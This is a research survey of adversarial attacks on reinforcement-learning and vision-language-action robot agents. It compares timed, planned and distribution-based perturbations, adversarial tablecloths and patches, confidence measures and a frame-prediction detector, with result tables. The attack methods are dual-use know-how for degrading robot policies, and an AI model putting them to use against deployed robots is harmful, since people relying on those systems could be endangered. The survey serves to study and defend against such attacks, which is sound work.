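The agent in this example stores its policy in a table of the best action for every cell, not in a neural network. Each action it takes is correct for the cell that the adversary reported. Making a network less sensitive to noise would not fix this weakness, because the policy depends on the agent's exact position.

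*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls an attacker "myopic" if it chooses each perturbation without considering later steps. Suppose an attacker can either make a robot waste a step, which loses the robot 1 point, or nudge it towards a pit, which loses it nothing immediately. If the robot falls in on the next step, it loses 10 points. A myopic attacker always chooses the wasted step, but one that learns from whole episodes can discover that the nudge does more damage.

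An adversary is hard to train when observations are images, because it has to output a change to thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues split the job between a "director", trained by reinforcement learning, which chooses the action the agent should take, and an "actor", which uses gradients to find the perturbation that best produces that action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has far less to learn than an adversary that must choose the change to every pixel.

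When an agent chooses its actions at random from a probability distribution, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget permits. Sun and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal attack of this form, so dividing the task between the director and the actor doesn't rule out the best attack, though training may still fail to find it.

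The table shows average scores from their experiments. In the first three rows, DQN agents play Atari games, and in the rest, PPO agents control simulated bodies. The myopic column gives scores under the most damaging of several attacks that treat each step separately.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best myopic attack | Learned adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
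| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The negative scores for HalfCheetah and Ant mean the attack made the body run backwards, whereas the best myopic attack only stopped it from getting far. On the Atari games, the adversary that had to design whole images learned almost nothing in the training time available. The director and actor did much better, but the advantage of planning varied between games, and in Seaquest they barely beat the best myopic attack.

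The Pong budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one brightness step, and the usual budget for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers is more than 150 times as large. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents may generally be more vulnerable than classifiers because their training losses and network designs differ.

Random noise had no effect on the Pong agent but reduced Hopper's score by a third. The linear explanation of adversarial examples suggests one reason. The worst perturbation shifts a unit's output in proportion to its number of inputs, n, whereas random changes partly cancel and typically shift it in proportion to √n. The worst perturbation is therefore about √n times as powerful as random noise, which is 168 times for an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs but only about 3 times for Hopper, which has 11. Ant has 111 inputs and lost only 7 per cent of its score to random noise, even though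 the limit on the noise was twice as large. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this can only be part of the explanation.

### When a wrong action matters

An attack that fools a classifier on 5 per cent of images leaves it right on the other 95 per cent. Suppose that an attack also fools an agent on 5 per cent of its observations, independently at each step, and that every error ends the episode. The chance of surviving T steps is then

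(1 − 0.05)ᵀ

which is 60 per cent for 10 steps and about 0.6 per cent for 100. A robot that must not touch a wall might be close to this case.

The agent survives much more often if it can usually recover from a wrong action. If it errs on 5 per cent of steps and only one error in ten ends the episode, the chance of failure at each step is 0.5 per cent, and the agent survives 100 steps about 61 per cent of the time. The same rate of wrong actions can therefore do far more damage in one task than in another.

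In Pong, an attack can change the agent's action without harming its play. Kos and Song noted that the game's six actions have only three distinct effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays still. An attack may therefore replace one action with another that has the same effect. A wrong move also does no harm if the agent has time to correct it, as when the ball is far away, an example given by Lin and colleagues.

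The damage adversarial noise does depends heavily on its timing. Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when the agent's estimate of its future return was above a threshold, which in Pong usually means it is about to win a point. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per game and was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, which came to about 125. Lin and colleagues timed their attack by how strongly the agent preferred some actions over others. It did as much damage as an attack on every step, while perturbing only about a quarter of them.

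The survival formula also assumes that errors are independent. An attacker who plans ahead can instead choose each error to make the next one more harmful.

### Attacking the whole action distribution

Many agents that control machines choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. Their policy is usually a bell curve over that range, from which they sample an action. In an ordinary PGD attack, the attacker samples one action from the policy and perturbs the observation to move the agent away from it. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* that the attack loses much of its effect this way, because the agent may pick a neighbouring action that works just as well, and a single sample gives little information about the rest of the distribution.

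Their attack, DAPGD, instead tries to reduce the overlap between the action distribution for the true observation s and the one for the perturbed observation s*. It uses PGD to maximise the Bhattacharyya distance

J = −ln ∫ √( π(a|s*) π(a|s) ) da

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With two actions, the integral becomes a sum. If an attack changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is about 0.51.

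Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on TRPO policies driving a simulated race car. The car had to reach a goal, drive in a circle or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table shows the average reward when each attack took 100 steps with a budget of 0.1.

| Task | No attack | PGD | TPGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

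DAPGD clearly outperformed PGD. Its lead over TPGD, an older attack that also compares whole output distributions, was small except on the button task. Most of the gain over PGD therefore seems to come from attacking the whole distribution, less from the choice of distance measure. Even so, the car kept more than three-quarters of its reward in two of the three tasks.

Attacking the whole action distribution can do less damage than attacking only the preferred action. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a myopic attack that maximises the change in the distribution left a DQN agent's Pong score at 15, while an attack that only lowered the probability of the preferred action brought it down to −10. A DQN agent always takes its top-ranked action, so changing the other probabilities has no effect unless the top action changes too.

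### Agents with a world model

Some newer agents learn a world model, which predicts how their actions will change their situation. Agents in the Dreamer family train their policy on futures that this model predicts. They also summarise what they have seen so far in an internal state, which they update with each new frame. A perturbed frame can therefore affect both the current action and the memory that later actions depend on.

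Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, built a benchmark to compare attacks on different parts of such agents. They tested four Dreamer-type agents on ten robot-arm tasks and ten other control tasks, using both one-step and ten-step gradient attacks. The attacks had five different aims:

- change the action distribution as much as possible
- raise the entropy of the action distribution
- lower the agent's estimate of its future return
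- move the internal state away from its correct value
- make the internal state disagree with the world model's prediction

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For one action drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so raising the entropy means widening the curve. The attack makes the agent less decisive without steering it toward any particular wrong action. This can lead to unsteady movements and missed contacts.

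The attack on the estimated return was the most damaging of the five attacks in 32 of the 80 agent-task pairings, the entropy attack in 28, and the attack that changes the action distribution in 12. The benchmark scores each agent by its average performance over a range of budgets, with a maximum score of 1. On the robot-arm tasks, R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, scored 0.87 under random noise, 0.59 when the attack changed its action distribution, and 0.47 when the attack raised its entropy.

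PGD tends to make a classifier confidently wrong, but here an attack designed to lower the agent's confidence was among the most harmful. The perturbation may also have shifted the centre of the bell curve, so the extra spread may not explain all the damage.

On four of the tasks, Zhang, Tan and colleagues also varied which frames they attacked. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores, averaged over the five attacks.

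| Frames perturbed | Five attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When three clean frames followed each perturbed one, the agent scored almost as well as it did under random noise, which is consistent with Kos and Song's result for perturbing every tenth frame in Pong. Attacking the first half of an episode did more harm than attacking the second. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to early errors that stay in the agent's memory and influence its later decisions. But an early attack can also leave a simulated body off balance or on the ground, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

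### Robots that follow written instructions

Much of the latest work attacks vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Many learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, but their actions still determine what they see next, so errors can build up as they do in policies trained on rewards.

In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an adversarial tablecloth. They optimised its pattern on one model, OpenVLA-OFT, and used it unchanged in simulation against two others, π0 and π0.5, on 40 tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. The pattern could differ from the plain cloth by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels, so it was clearly visible. They also made random patterns with the same average and maximum difference from the plain cloth. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

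| Cloth | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.75 | 94.00 |
| Plain | 75.75 | 92.75 |
| Random pattern | 56.00 | 86.42 |
| Adversarial pattern | 13.25 | 49.00 |

The tablecloth is a physical version of a universal perturbation, because one pattern worked across tasks and models. The plain and random cloths used as controls showed that much of π0's performance loss came from having an unfamiliar patterned cloth on the table, rather than from the adversarial pattern itself. *UniTexture* (2026) applies the same idea to an object's surface, using one texture to disrupt a robot policy across many tasks.

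Ordinary image noise is much less of a problem for π0.5, which succeeded on 89.0 per cent of tasks with noisy images in a comparison in *CogACT2* (2026). However, an attacker with full access to a model may be able to stop it completely. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that π0-FAST, a relative of π0, failed 14.5 per cent of its tests without interference, 20.8 per cent with a harmless patch in view, and all of them with the adversarial patch.

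Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how much of the damage remains after an attack stops. They put an adversarial patch in a simulated robot's camera images. After the patch began to change the robot's movements, they removed it at different times and let the robot continue with clean images.

For comparison, they disturbed the robot's movements by the same amount in random directions and tried a patch of the same size with random contents. OpenVLA-OFT plans its movements in chunks of eight steps, and five chunks take two seconds. The table shows the percentage of long tasks the robot still completed, with 69 to 77 episodes per row.

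| Chunks after the patch took effect | Adversarial patch | Random errors of equal size | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 95.7 |

The robot recovered from most random errors, even though they were as large as those the attack caused. Random errors might cancel out over time, so Wu, Guo and colleagues also pushed the robot in one randomly chosen direction throughout. It still completed 87.0 per cent of tasks after five chunks. The harm therefore depended much more on the direction in which the attack pushed the robot than on how hard or how steadily it pushed.

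*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a few example runs. An older universal patch caused brief detours, but the robot usually recovered. A patch designed to bend the robot's path sent it off course despite its attempts to correct itself.

The damage persists after the patch is removed, so a defence has to act quickly as well as correctly. In the long tasks tested by Wu, Guo and colleagues, removing the patch five chunks after it took effect was too late in nearly two-thirds of episodes.

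## What does an agent's confidence in an action measure?

A defence that must act within a few steps needs a signal at every step, and the policy's output is an obvious candidate because the agent already computes it. Researchers have derived several measures of confidence from this output, and the measures can give conflicting results for the same state. A high value can mean that a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's return, but it can also result from the training method or the size of the rewards.

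### Measures based on the action distribution

The simplest measure is the largest action probability, the counterpart of a classifier's softmax confidence:

m(s) = maxₐ π(a|s)

It ignores how the rest of the probability is divided. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability, and ln n when n actions are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts it from 1. Lin and colleagues timed their attack with a third measure, the agent's preference for its most likely action over its least likely one:

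c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

The table compares these measures for three made-up distributions over four actions, and adds the difference between the two largest probabilities.

| Action probabilities | Largest probability | 1 − H / ln 4 | Preference | Top two apart by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
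| 0.49, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An agent with action probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 has almost ruled out two actions but is split between the other two. It is more confident than an agent with 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17 when measured by entropy or preference, but less confident when measured by the difference between the top two probabilities. An attacker who wants to force a terrible action would care about the actions the agent has ruled out, while a defender who wants to know how easily noise could change the agent's choice would care more about the top two.

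### Q-values and the action gap

For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues first converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

p(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σᵦ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

They then took the difference between the largest and smallest p. The temperature T controls how sharp the distribution is, and they set it to 1.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.9. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and the preference is about 0.03. With Q-values of 10, 5 and 5, the preference is about 0.98. The measure correctly distinguishes a state where the choice hardly matters from one where a wrong action halves the return.

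Dividing every reward in the task by ten changes the Q-values from 10, 5 and 5 to 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the preference falls from 0.98 to about 0.18. The best action is the same and a wrong one still loses half the return, but an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer strike. Lowering T to 0.1 would restore the preference to 0.98, so a temperature is only meaningful relative to the size of the rewards. The preference also levels off near 1, so it can't be used to tell a bad mistake from a far worse one. With the original rewards and temperature, making the wrong actions 50 points worse than the best one, instead of 5, raises the preference only from 0.98 to 1.00.

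Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used the Q-values directly. For a state with two actions, the action gap is

g(s) = |Q\*(s, 1) − Q\*(s, 2)|

where Q\* is the Q-value under the best possible policy. With more actions, it is the difference between the best and the second best. The gaps in the example are 0.1 and 5. They also shrink when the rewards do, and *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, so a gap can be made arbitrarily large without changing what the agent does.

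Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly even though their estimated Q-values are far from correct. When an agent compares two actions, it still ranks the better one higher if each estimate is wrong by less than half the gap between their true Q-values. With a smaller gap, the agent may choose the wrong action, but it loses little by doing so. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the same trade-off, in which a large gap makes a mistake more harmful but less likely.

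This leads to a bound on the loss. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth, where ε is now an estimation error and not a perturbation budget. The agent can choose wrongly only in states with a gap of at most 2ε, so each mistake costs at most 2ε. If the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most k·tᶻ, for some constants k and z, the average cost per step is at most

2ε · k(2ε)ᶻ = k(2ε)¹⁺ᶻ

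Farahmand's theorem multiplies this by a factor that accounts for how mistakes add up over later steps. When small gaps are rare, z is large and the loss shrinks much faster than the error. If z is 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) applied the idea by changing the learning rule to widen the gap, and the agents performed significantly better.

The action gap is an imperfect measure of what is at stake, though, partly because it is zero whenever the best action has a duplicate. Kos and Song noted that some of Pong's joystick actions have the same effect, so the gap can be zero however close the ball is. Lin and colleagues' preference avoids this problem because it compares the best action with the worst instead of the second best.

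As *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out, the action gap also measures how much expected return an agent loses by departing from the best policy once. If an agent makes 60 decisions a second, one wrong move rarely does any harm, but 20 in a row could. The gap can therefore be tiny in a state where a sustained attack would be disastrous.

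### Confidence in continuous actions

An agent with a continuous range of actions draws its action from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ(s) and variance σ(s)², instead of assigning each action a probability. A small variance means that the agent would choose nearly the same action every time, so researchers treat it as high confidence. Some training methods learn one variance for all states, and that variance gives no information about the current state.

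Unlike the entropy of a discrete distribution, the entropy of a Gaussian has no upper limit and can be negative. For one action, it is negative when σ is less than about 0.24. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* clips the entropy to between 0 and 10 before rescaling it. This would give full confidence to a policy with a σ of 0.2 and also to one with a σ of 0.02, although few states in its experiments fell outside the limits. The entropy also depends on the action's units. Expressing a steering angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies σ by 57 and adds about 4 to the entropy, without changing how the car drives.

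In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) found another problem when they looked for critical states, in which a wrong action greatly reduces the return. They first defined these as states where the policy's entropy is below a threshold. But an agent that earns a bonus for high entropy can exploit the limits on its actions to keep its entropy high while acting almost the same way every time. Suppose the environment clips every steering command to between −1 and 1. A policy with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 steers at 1 almost every time, but it has the same entropy as a policy with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, whose steering varies across the whole range.

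They therefore preferred a definition based on Q-values. A state is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. The difference estimates how much worse it would be to act at random for one step. For continuous actions, this definition requires dividing the range into a finite set of options.

### Three reasons for a flat distribution

An agent may spread its probability evenly across actions because they are equally good. When the ball in Pong is far away, for example, a weak preference for any one action accurately reflects that the choice makes little difference.

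The agent may also lack the experience to tell the actions apart. In a state it rarely met in training, one action may be far better than the rest without the agent having learned this. Its Q-values may also be close together, in which case comparing them with the action distribution doesn't show whether the agent lacks experience or the actions are about equally good.

Or the training may have rewarded randomness. Many methods add an entropy bonus so that the agent keeps exploring. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises

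E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + αH(sₜ) ) ]

where α sets the size of the bonus. In a one-step task with rewards of 1 and 0 for two actions, the best policy under this objective chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time if α is 1, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time if α is 0.1. Both agents know exactly what the actions are worth.

An entropy bonus during training can make an agent's confidence more informative. Without one, training may produce an almost deterministic policy, whose low entropy would make every state look critical. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues therefore used a bonus, which encourages the agent to act more randomly where the choice of action matters less.

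Too large a bonus can also make the Q-values inaccurate. In an experiment in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raising α from 0.1 to 0.15 spread the policy over the whole range of actions early in training. The critic, the network that estimates Q-values, was then estimating values for actions on which it had little data, and its estimates diverged.

### Using confidence to time an attack

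Lin and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent has a strong preference when the choice matters. Their timed attack perturbs an observation only if

c(s) ≥ β

where the attacker sets the threshold β. Each perturbation tries to make the agent take its least preferred action, and no pixel changes by more than about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising β reduces the number of attacked steps.

Lin and colleagues tested A3C and DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command. Their timed attack needed only about 25 per cent of steps, on average, to match a constant attack, which suggests that strong preferences often coincide with high stakes. But they didn't compare it with the same number of randomly timed perturbations, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from the timing.

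Kos and Song made a comparison of that kind in Pong, but they timed their attack by the agent's estimate of its future return, which is different from its confidence in an action. For example, an agent that is about to win a point whatever it does has a high expected return but no reason to prefer one action over another.

### Finding the worst action

Lin and colleagues' attack also assumes that the agent's least preferred action is the most harmful one. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proved that this is true of an optimal policy under certain conditions. The policy must have the highest expected Q-value in each state among all policies whose entropy is at least some minimum C. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives, for every action,

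Q(s, a) = λ + μₛ( ln π(a|s) + 1 )

where λ and μₛ are the same for all actions in the state. The policy is therefore a softmax of the Q-values with temperature μₛ:

π(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a)/μₛ )

The least likely action then has the lowest Q-value. An attacker who can see only the action distribution can use it in place of the Q-values. The perturbation δ that minimises the expected Q-value is the one that maximises the cross-entropy

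−Σₐ π(a|s + δ) ln π(a|s)

because ln π(a|s) is just a shifted and rescaled Q-value.

The proof assumes that every action has a positive probability and that the entropy minimum actually constrains the policy. Real training only approximates such a policy. The Q-values describe what happens if the agent plays normally after the current step, so the attack doesn't plan ahead. Wang writes that the agent will certainly take the worst action, but the perturbation budget may be too small to guarantee this.

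Wang tested the attack on PPO agents, using seven steps of PGD and changing each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives average scores over 2,500 episodes.

| Attack | Boxing | Space Invaders | Carnival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 2,836 | 4,387 |
| Random noise | 98.7 | 2,846 | 4,389 |
| Away from the most likely action | 11.2 | 133 | 766 |
| Towards the least likely action | −8.9 | 68 | 524 |
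| Maximum cross-entropy | −5.7 | 63 | 542 |

In all three games, attacks that used the agent's low-ranked actions did more damage than one that only drove it away from its top-ranked action. The ranking therefore contains information about which actions are harmful, even in policies that aren't exactly optimal.

The theorem is much less useful for deciding when to attack, because μₛ can differ between states. If the entropy minimum is the same in every state, the state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.9 has the same action probabilities as the state with 10, 5 and 5, because μₛ is 50 times as large in the second. The agent would look equally confident in both. A fixed entropy bonus doesn't have this effect, since α is the same in every state. So whether confidence can be compared between states depends on how the training method controls randomness.

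### Does confidence show what is at stake?

Grushin, Woods and colleagues tested this directly in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They defined the true criticality of a moment as the return the agent would lose, on average, if it took n random actions from that moment and then returned to its policy. They measured true criticality by replaying the game many times from the same point, and compared it with a version of Lin and colleagues' preference.

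For A3C agents, the measure was the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities, which doesn't level off near 1 as the original measure does. If the policy is a softmax of the Q-values, this difference equals the difference between the best and worst Q-values divided by the temperature. For agents trained with APE-X, a method based on DQN, the measure was the difference in Q-values itself.

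In Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game, they found a "noisy, weak relationship". For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action rarely mattered unless the measure was above 5, but 16 random actions did noticeable harm even when the measure was about 1. Many moments with a high measure had a true criticality of almost zero. In Pong, the A3C agent's measure didn't rise steadily with true criticality and seemed to understate the stakes when it was between 4 and 8. That agent won nearly every point, so playing well doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences reflect the stakes.

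The measure was still far better than chance at flagging danger. In Beamrider, it was in the top 5 per cent of its values just before 47 per cent of A3C's deaths and 22 per cent of APE-X's. A person who watched only the moments when the measure was that high would miss most of the deaths, and a warning one step before a death may come too late.

These deaths also show that strong preferences can be wrong, since the agent's own choices led to the deaths and it often had a strong preference just beforehand. Grushin and colleagues suggest that it had learned to favour an action that usually worked in similar situations. Confidence can then correctly indicate that the moment matters, even though the preferred action is a mistake.

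Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *CARL*. They studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each action is a piece of text, such as a search query or a summary of a page. For each of 294 states, they had the agent choose several actions, let it continue from each, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The choice of action made almost no difference in more than half of the states, but the standard deviation was above 0.4 in about 10 per cent.

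The critical states had higher entropy, meaning the agent was less confident in them. A randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-critical one about 71 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Shen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on uncertain states, and their agent outperformed one trained in the usual way while learning from 72 per cent fewer actions.

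The disagreement with Lin and colleagues comes largely from the definition. Shen and colleagues drew the alternative actions from the agent's own policy. Suppose that one action earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the agent picks the good one with probability p. The standard deviation of the reward is

√( p(1 − p) )

which is 0.5 if p is 0.5, but only about 0.1 if p is 0.99. A state in which a wrong action would be fatal thus counts as uncritical when the agent almost always gets it right. For training, that makes sense, because there is little left to learn there. An attacker would want exactly such a state, since the agent has a whole point to lose and would rarely lose it without interference.

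Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for critical states without using confidence. They trained a separate policy to select a limited number of states in which replacing the victim's action with a random one does the most harm. They tested it in three driving tasks and three simulated contests between two bodies. The table gives the share of episodes in which the victim failed.

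| Task | No random actions | In random states | In selected states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Blocking a runner | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Penalty kicks | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Motorway merge | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Motorway exit | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Motorway cut-in | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The same number of random actions caused about five to twelve times as many additional failures in the selected states as in randomly chosen ones. This comparison, which Lin and colleagues' experiment lacked, is strong evidence that a few states decide the outcome, but it doesn't show that the agent's confidence would have identified those states.

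### Are policies and Q-values calibrated?

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the forecasts it makes with 80 per cent confidence should come true. An action probability is how often a policy will choose an action, not a forecast. If a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.8, it will go left 80 per cent of the time, whether or not left is a good choice. Before researchers can test an agent's calibration, they must decide what the number is supposed to predict, such as whether the action is the best one or whether the agent will complete its task.

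Maximising return doesn't encourage calibration to the chance of success. Suppose that one action succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. An agent that chooses the better one with probability p has an expected success rate of

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest when p is 1, so a perfectly trained agent would be fully confident in an action that fails 40 per cent of the time. An entropy bonus would lower p, but to a value that depends on α.

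*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in language models trained on rewards for answers that a program can check, and argues that this is a structural consequence of rewarding whole answers for being correct. Calibration also depends on details of the training method. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to answer made-up questions with a probability, where the true probabilities were known. Models trained with GRPO, a common method, moved to the lowest or highest probability they could state. Models were well calibrated when trained with PPO, or with GRPO without the step that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. However, these probabilities were the models' answers, not their confidence in choosing those answers.

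For robots, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether action probabilities predict success at the task. They studied four vision-language-action models that choose each part of a movement from a fixed set of options. For most of the tests, confidence was the average of the largest probabilities for the parts of the first movement. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence C and the actual success rate at that confidence:

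ECE = E[ |P(success | C) − C| ]

For two of the models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, this error tended to be lower on sets of tasks where they succeeded more often. The other two showed no clear pattern. With OpenVLA, averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the error by up to about 40 per cent without changing the robot's movements.

Calibration also changed during a task. Confidence at the current step became much more reliable between the start and the halfway point, when the difference between successful and failed attempts was usually largest. Its reliability then stopped improving or got worse. After an irreversible mistake, a robot's confidence in its next movement may still be high even though it can no longer complete the task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence fell sharply well before the robot knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence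 fell below the warning threshold while the robot was grasping the bottle, but the robot succeeded.

Q-values, unlike action probabilities, are meant to be forecasts, so their calibration can be tested by checking whether the agent earns the return they predict. *Start Classifying* (2026) compared the values from a language model's critic with the average result of 256 continuations from the same point. The standard critic's values were too high when failure was likely and too low when success was likely. Such errors make good and bad options look more alike than they are, and so would understate how much the choice between them matters. A critic trained to sort values into categories had almost no such bias.

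Recalibrating the values afterwards can help. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) grouped actions in the Hopper task by their predicted Q-values and checked each group's predictions against the reward received plus the predicted value of the next step. A simple correction reduced the calibration error by just over a fifth.

The errors can be worst for poor actions, where an accurate warning would be most useful. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied real robots learning tasks such as inserting a part, with a person stepping in when the robot went wrong. Because the person's help led to success, an existing training method also credited the poor actions that had made the help necessary. The critic's Q-values for those actions were therefore consistently higher than the returns that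 followed.

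## Can an agent tell from its own action distribution that it is under attack?

The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tried this with entropy in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, but to detect unfamiliar states rather than attacks. They trained PPO agents on four levels of CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin, and kept the eight agents that reached the maximum return. They tested whether entropy was higher in newly generated levels than in the four training levels.

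Entropy was a weak signal, with a median AUROC of 0.63 across the eight agents and a range of 0.52 to 0.76. The same networks had a higher median, 0.74, after just their first training update. At that stage a network has hardly any information about which actions are good, so its entropy can't have been measuring well-founded doubt about what to do. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that help it play.

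Attacks are hard to detect from the entropy of an agent's action distribution because they can raise or lower it. PGD often makes classifiers overconfident, while the entropy attack makes Dreamer agents less confident. Entropy is also high in many harmless states. More successful detectors compare the agent's output with a reference, which may come from a predicted frame, the agent's past behaviour or slightly altered versions of the same observation.

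### Comparing observed and predicted frames

An agent's recent frames and actions give a good idea of what it should see next. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector on this. Three of the four authors had also worked on the timed attack. Their method has four steps:

1. A separate network predicts the current frame from the previous frames and the actions the agent took.
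2. The policy computes one action distribution from the predicted frame x̂ and another from the observed frame x.
3. The detector adds up the differences between the two distributions and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.
4. After an alarm, the agent chooses its action from the predicted frame instead of the observed one.

The total in the third step is

D = Σₐ |π(a|x̂) − π(a|x)|

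D ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no action in common. If the agent assigns three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the predicted frame, and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 on the observed frame, D is 1.6. If the probabilities change from 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, the preferred action also changes, but D is only 0.02. The detector therefore responds most strongly when an attack overturns a confident choice, which is useful as long as the agent's confidence reflects how much the choice matters.

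Lin and colleagues tested visual foresight on DQN agents in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained the prediction network on a million frames from each game, and attacked half the steps with FGSM and two stronger gradient attacks, changing pixels by at most 0.003. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, because including failed attempts could have made the detector look better than it was. Visual foresight compared well with three detectors designed for classifiers, which examine one input at a time.

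Acting on the predicted frame also kept the agents' scores high when a large share of steps was under attack, while choosing a random action after each alarm did not. In Pong, detection improved as the prediction network's error fell. Because the method depends so heavily on accurate predictions, it suits games and controlled settings better than less predictable ones such as a busy street.

The prediction network uses earlier frames, which an attacker may also have altered. Lin and colleagues expected this to do little harm because the perturbations target the policy, not the prediction network. They assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence.

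Tekgul and colleagues later rebuilt the method for their own DQN agents and tested it against universal perturbations, which reuse one pattern throughout an episode. The table shows average scores over ten episodes with a perturbation budget of 0.01. One of the two averaged-gradient attacks recomputes its pattern each episode, and the other computes it once in advance.

| Attack | Pong, undefended | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, undefended | Freeway, visual foresight |
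|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 34 | 32 |
| FGSM on every frame | −21 | 21 | 0 | 32.6 |
| Universal, separate pattern for each of four frames | −21 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
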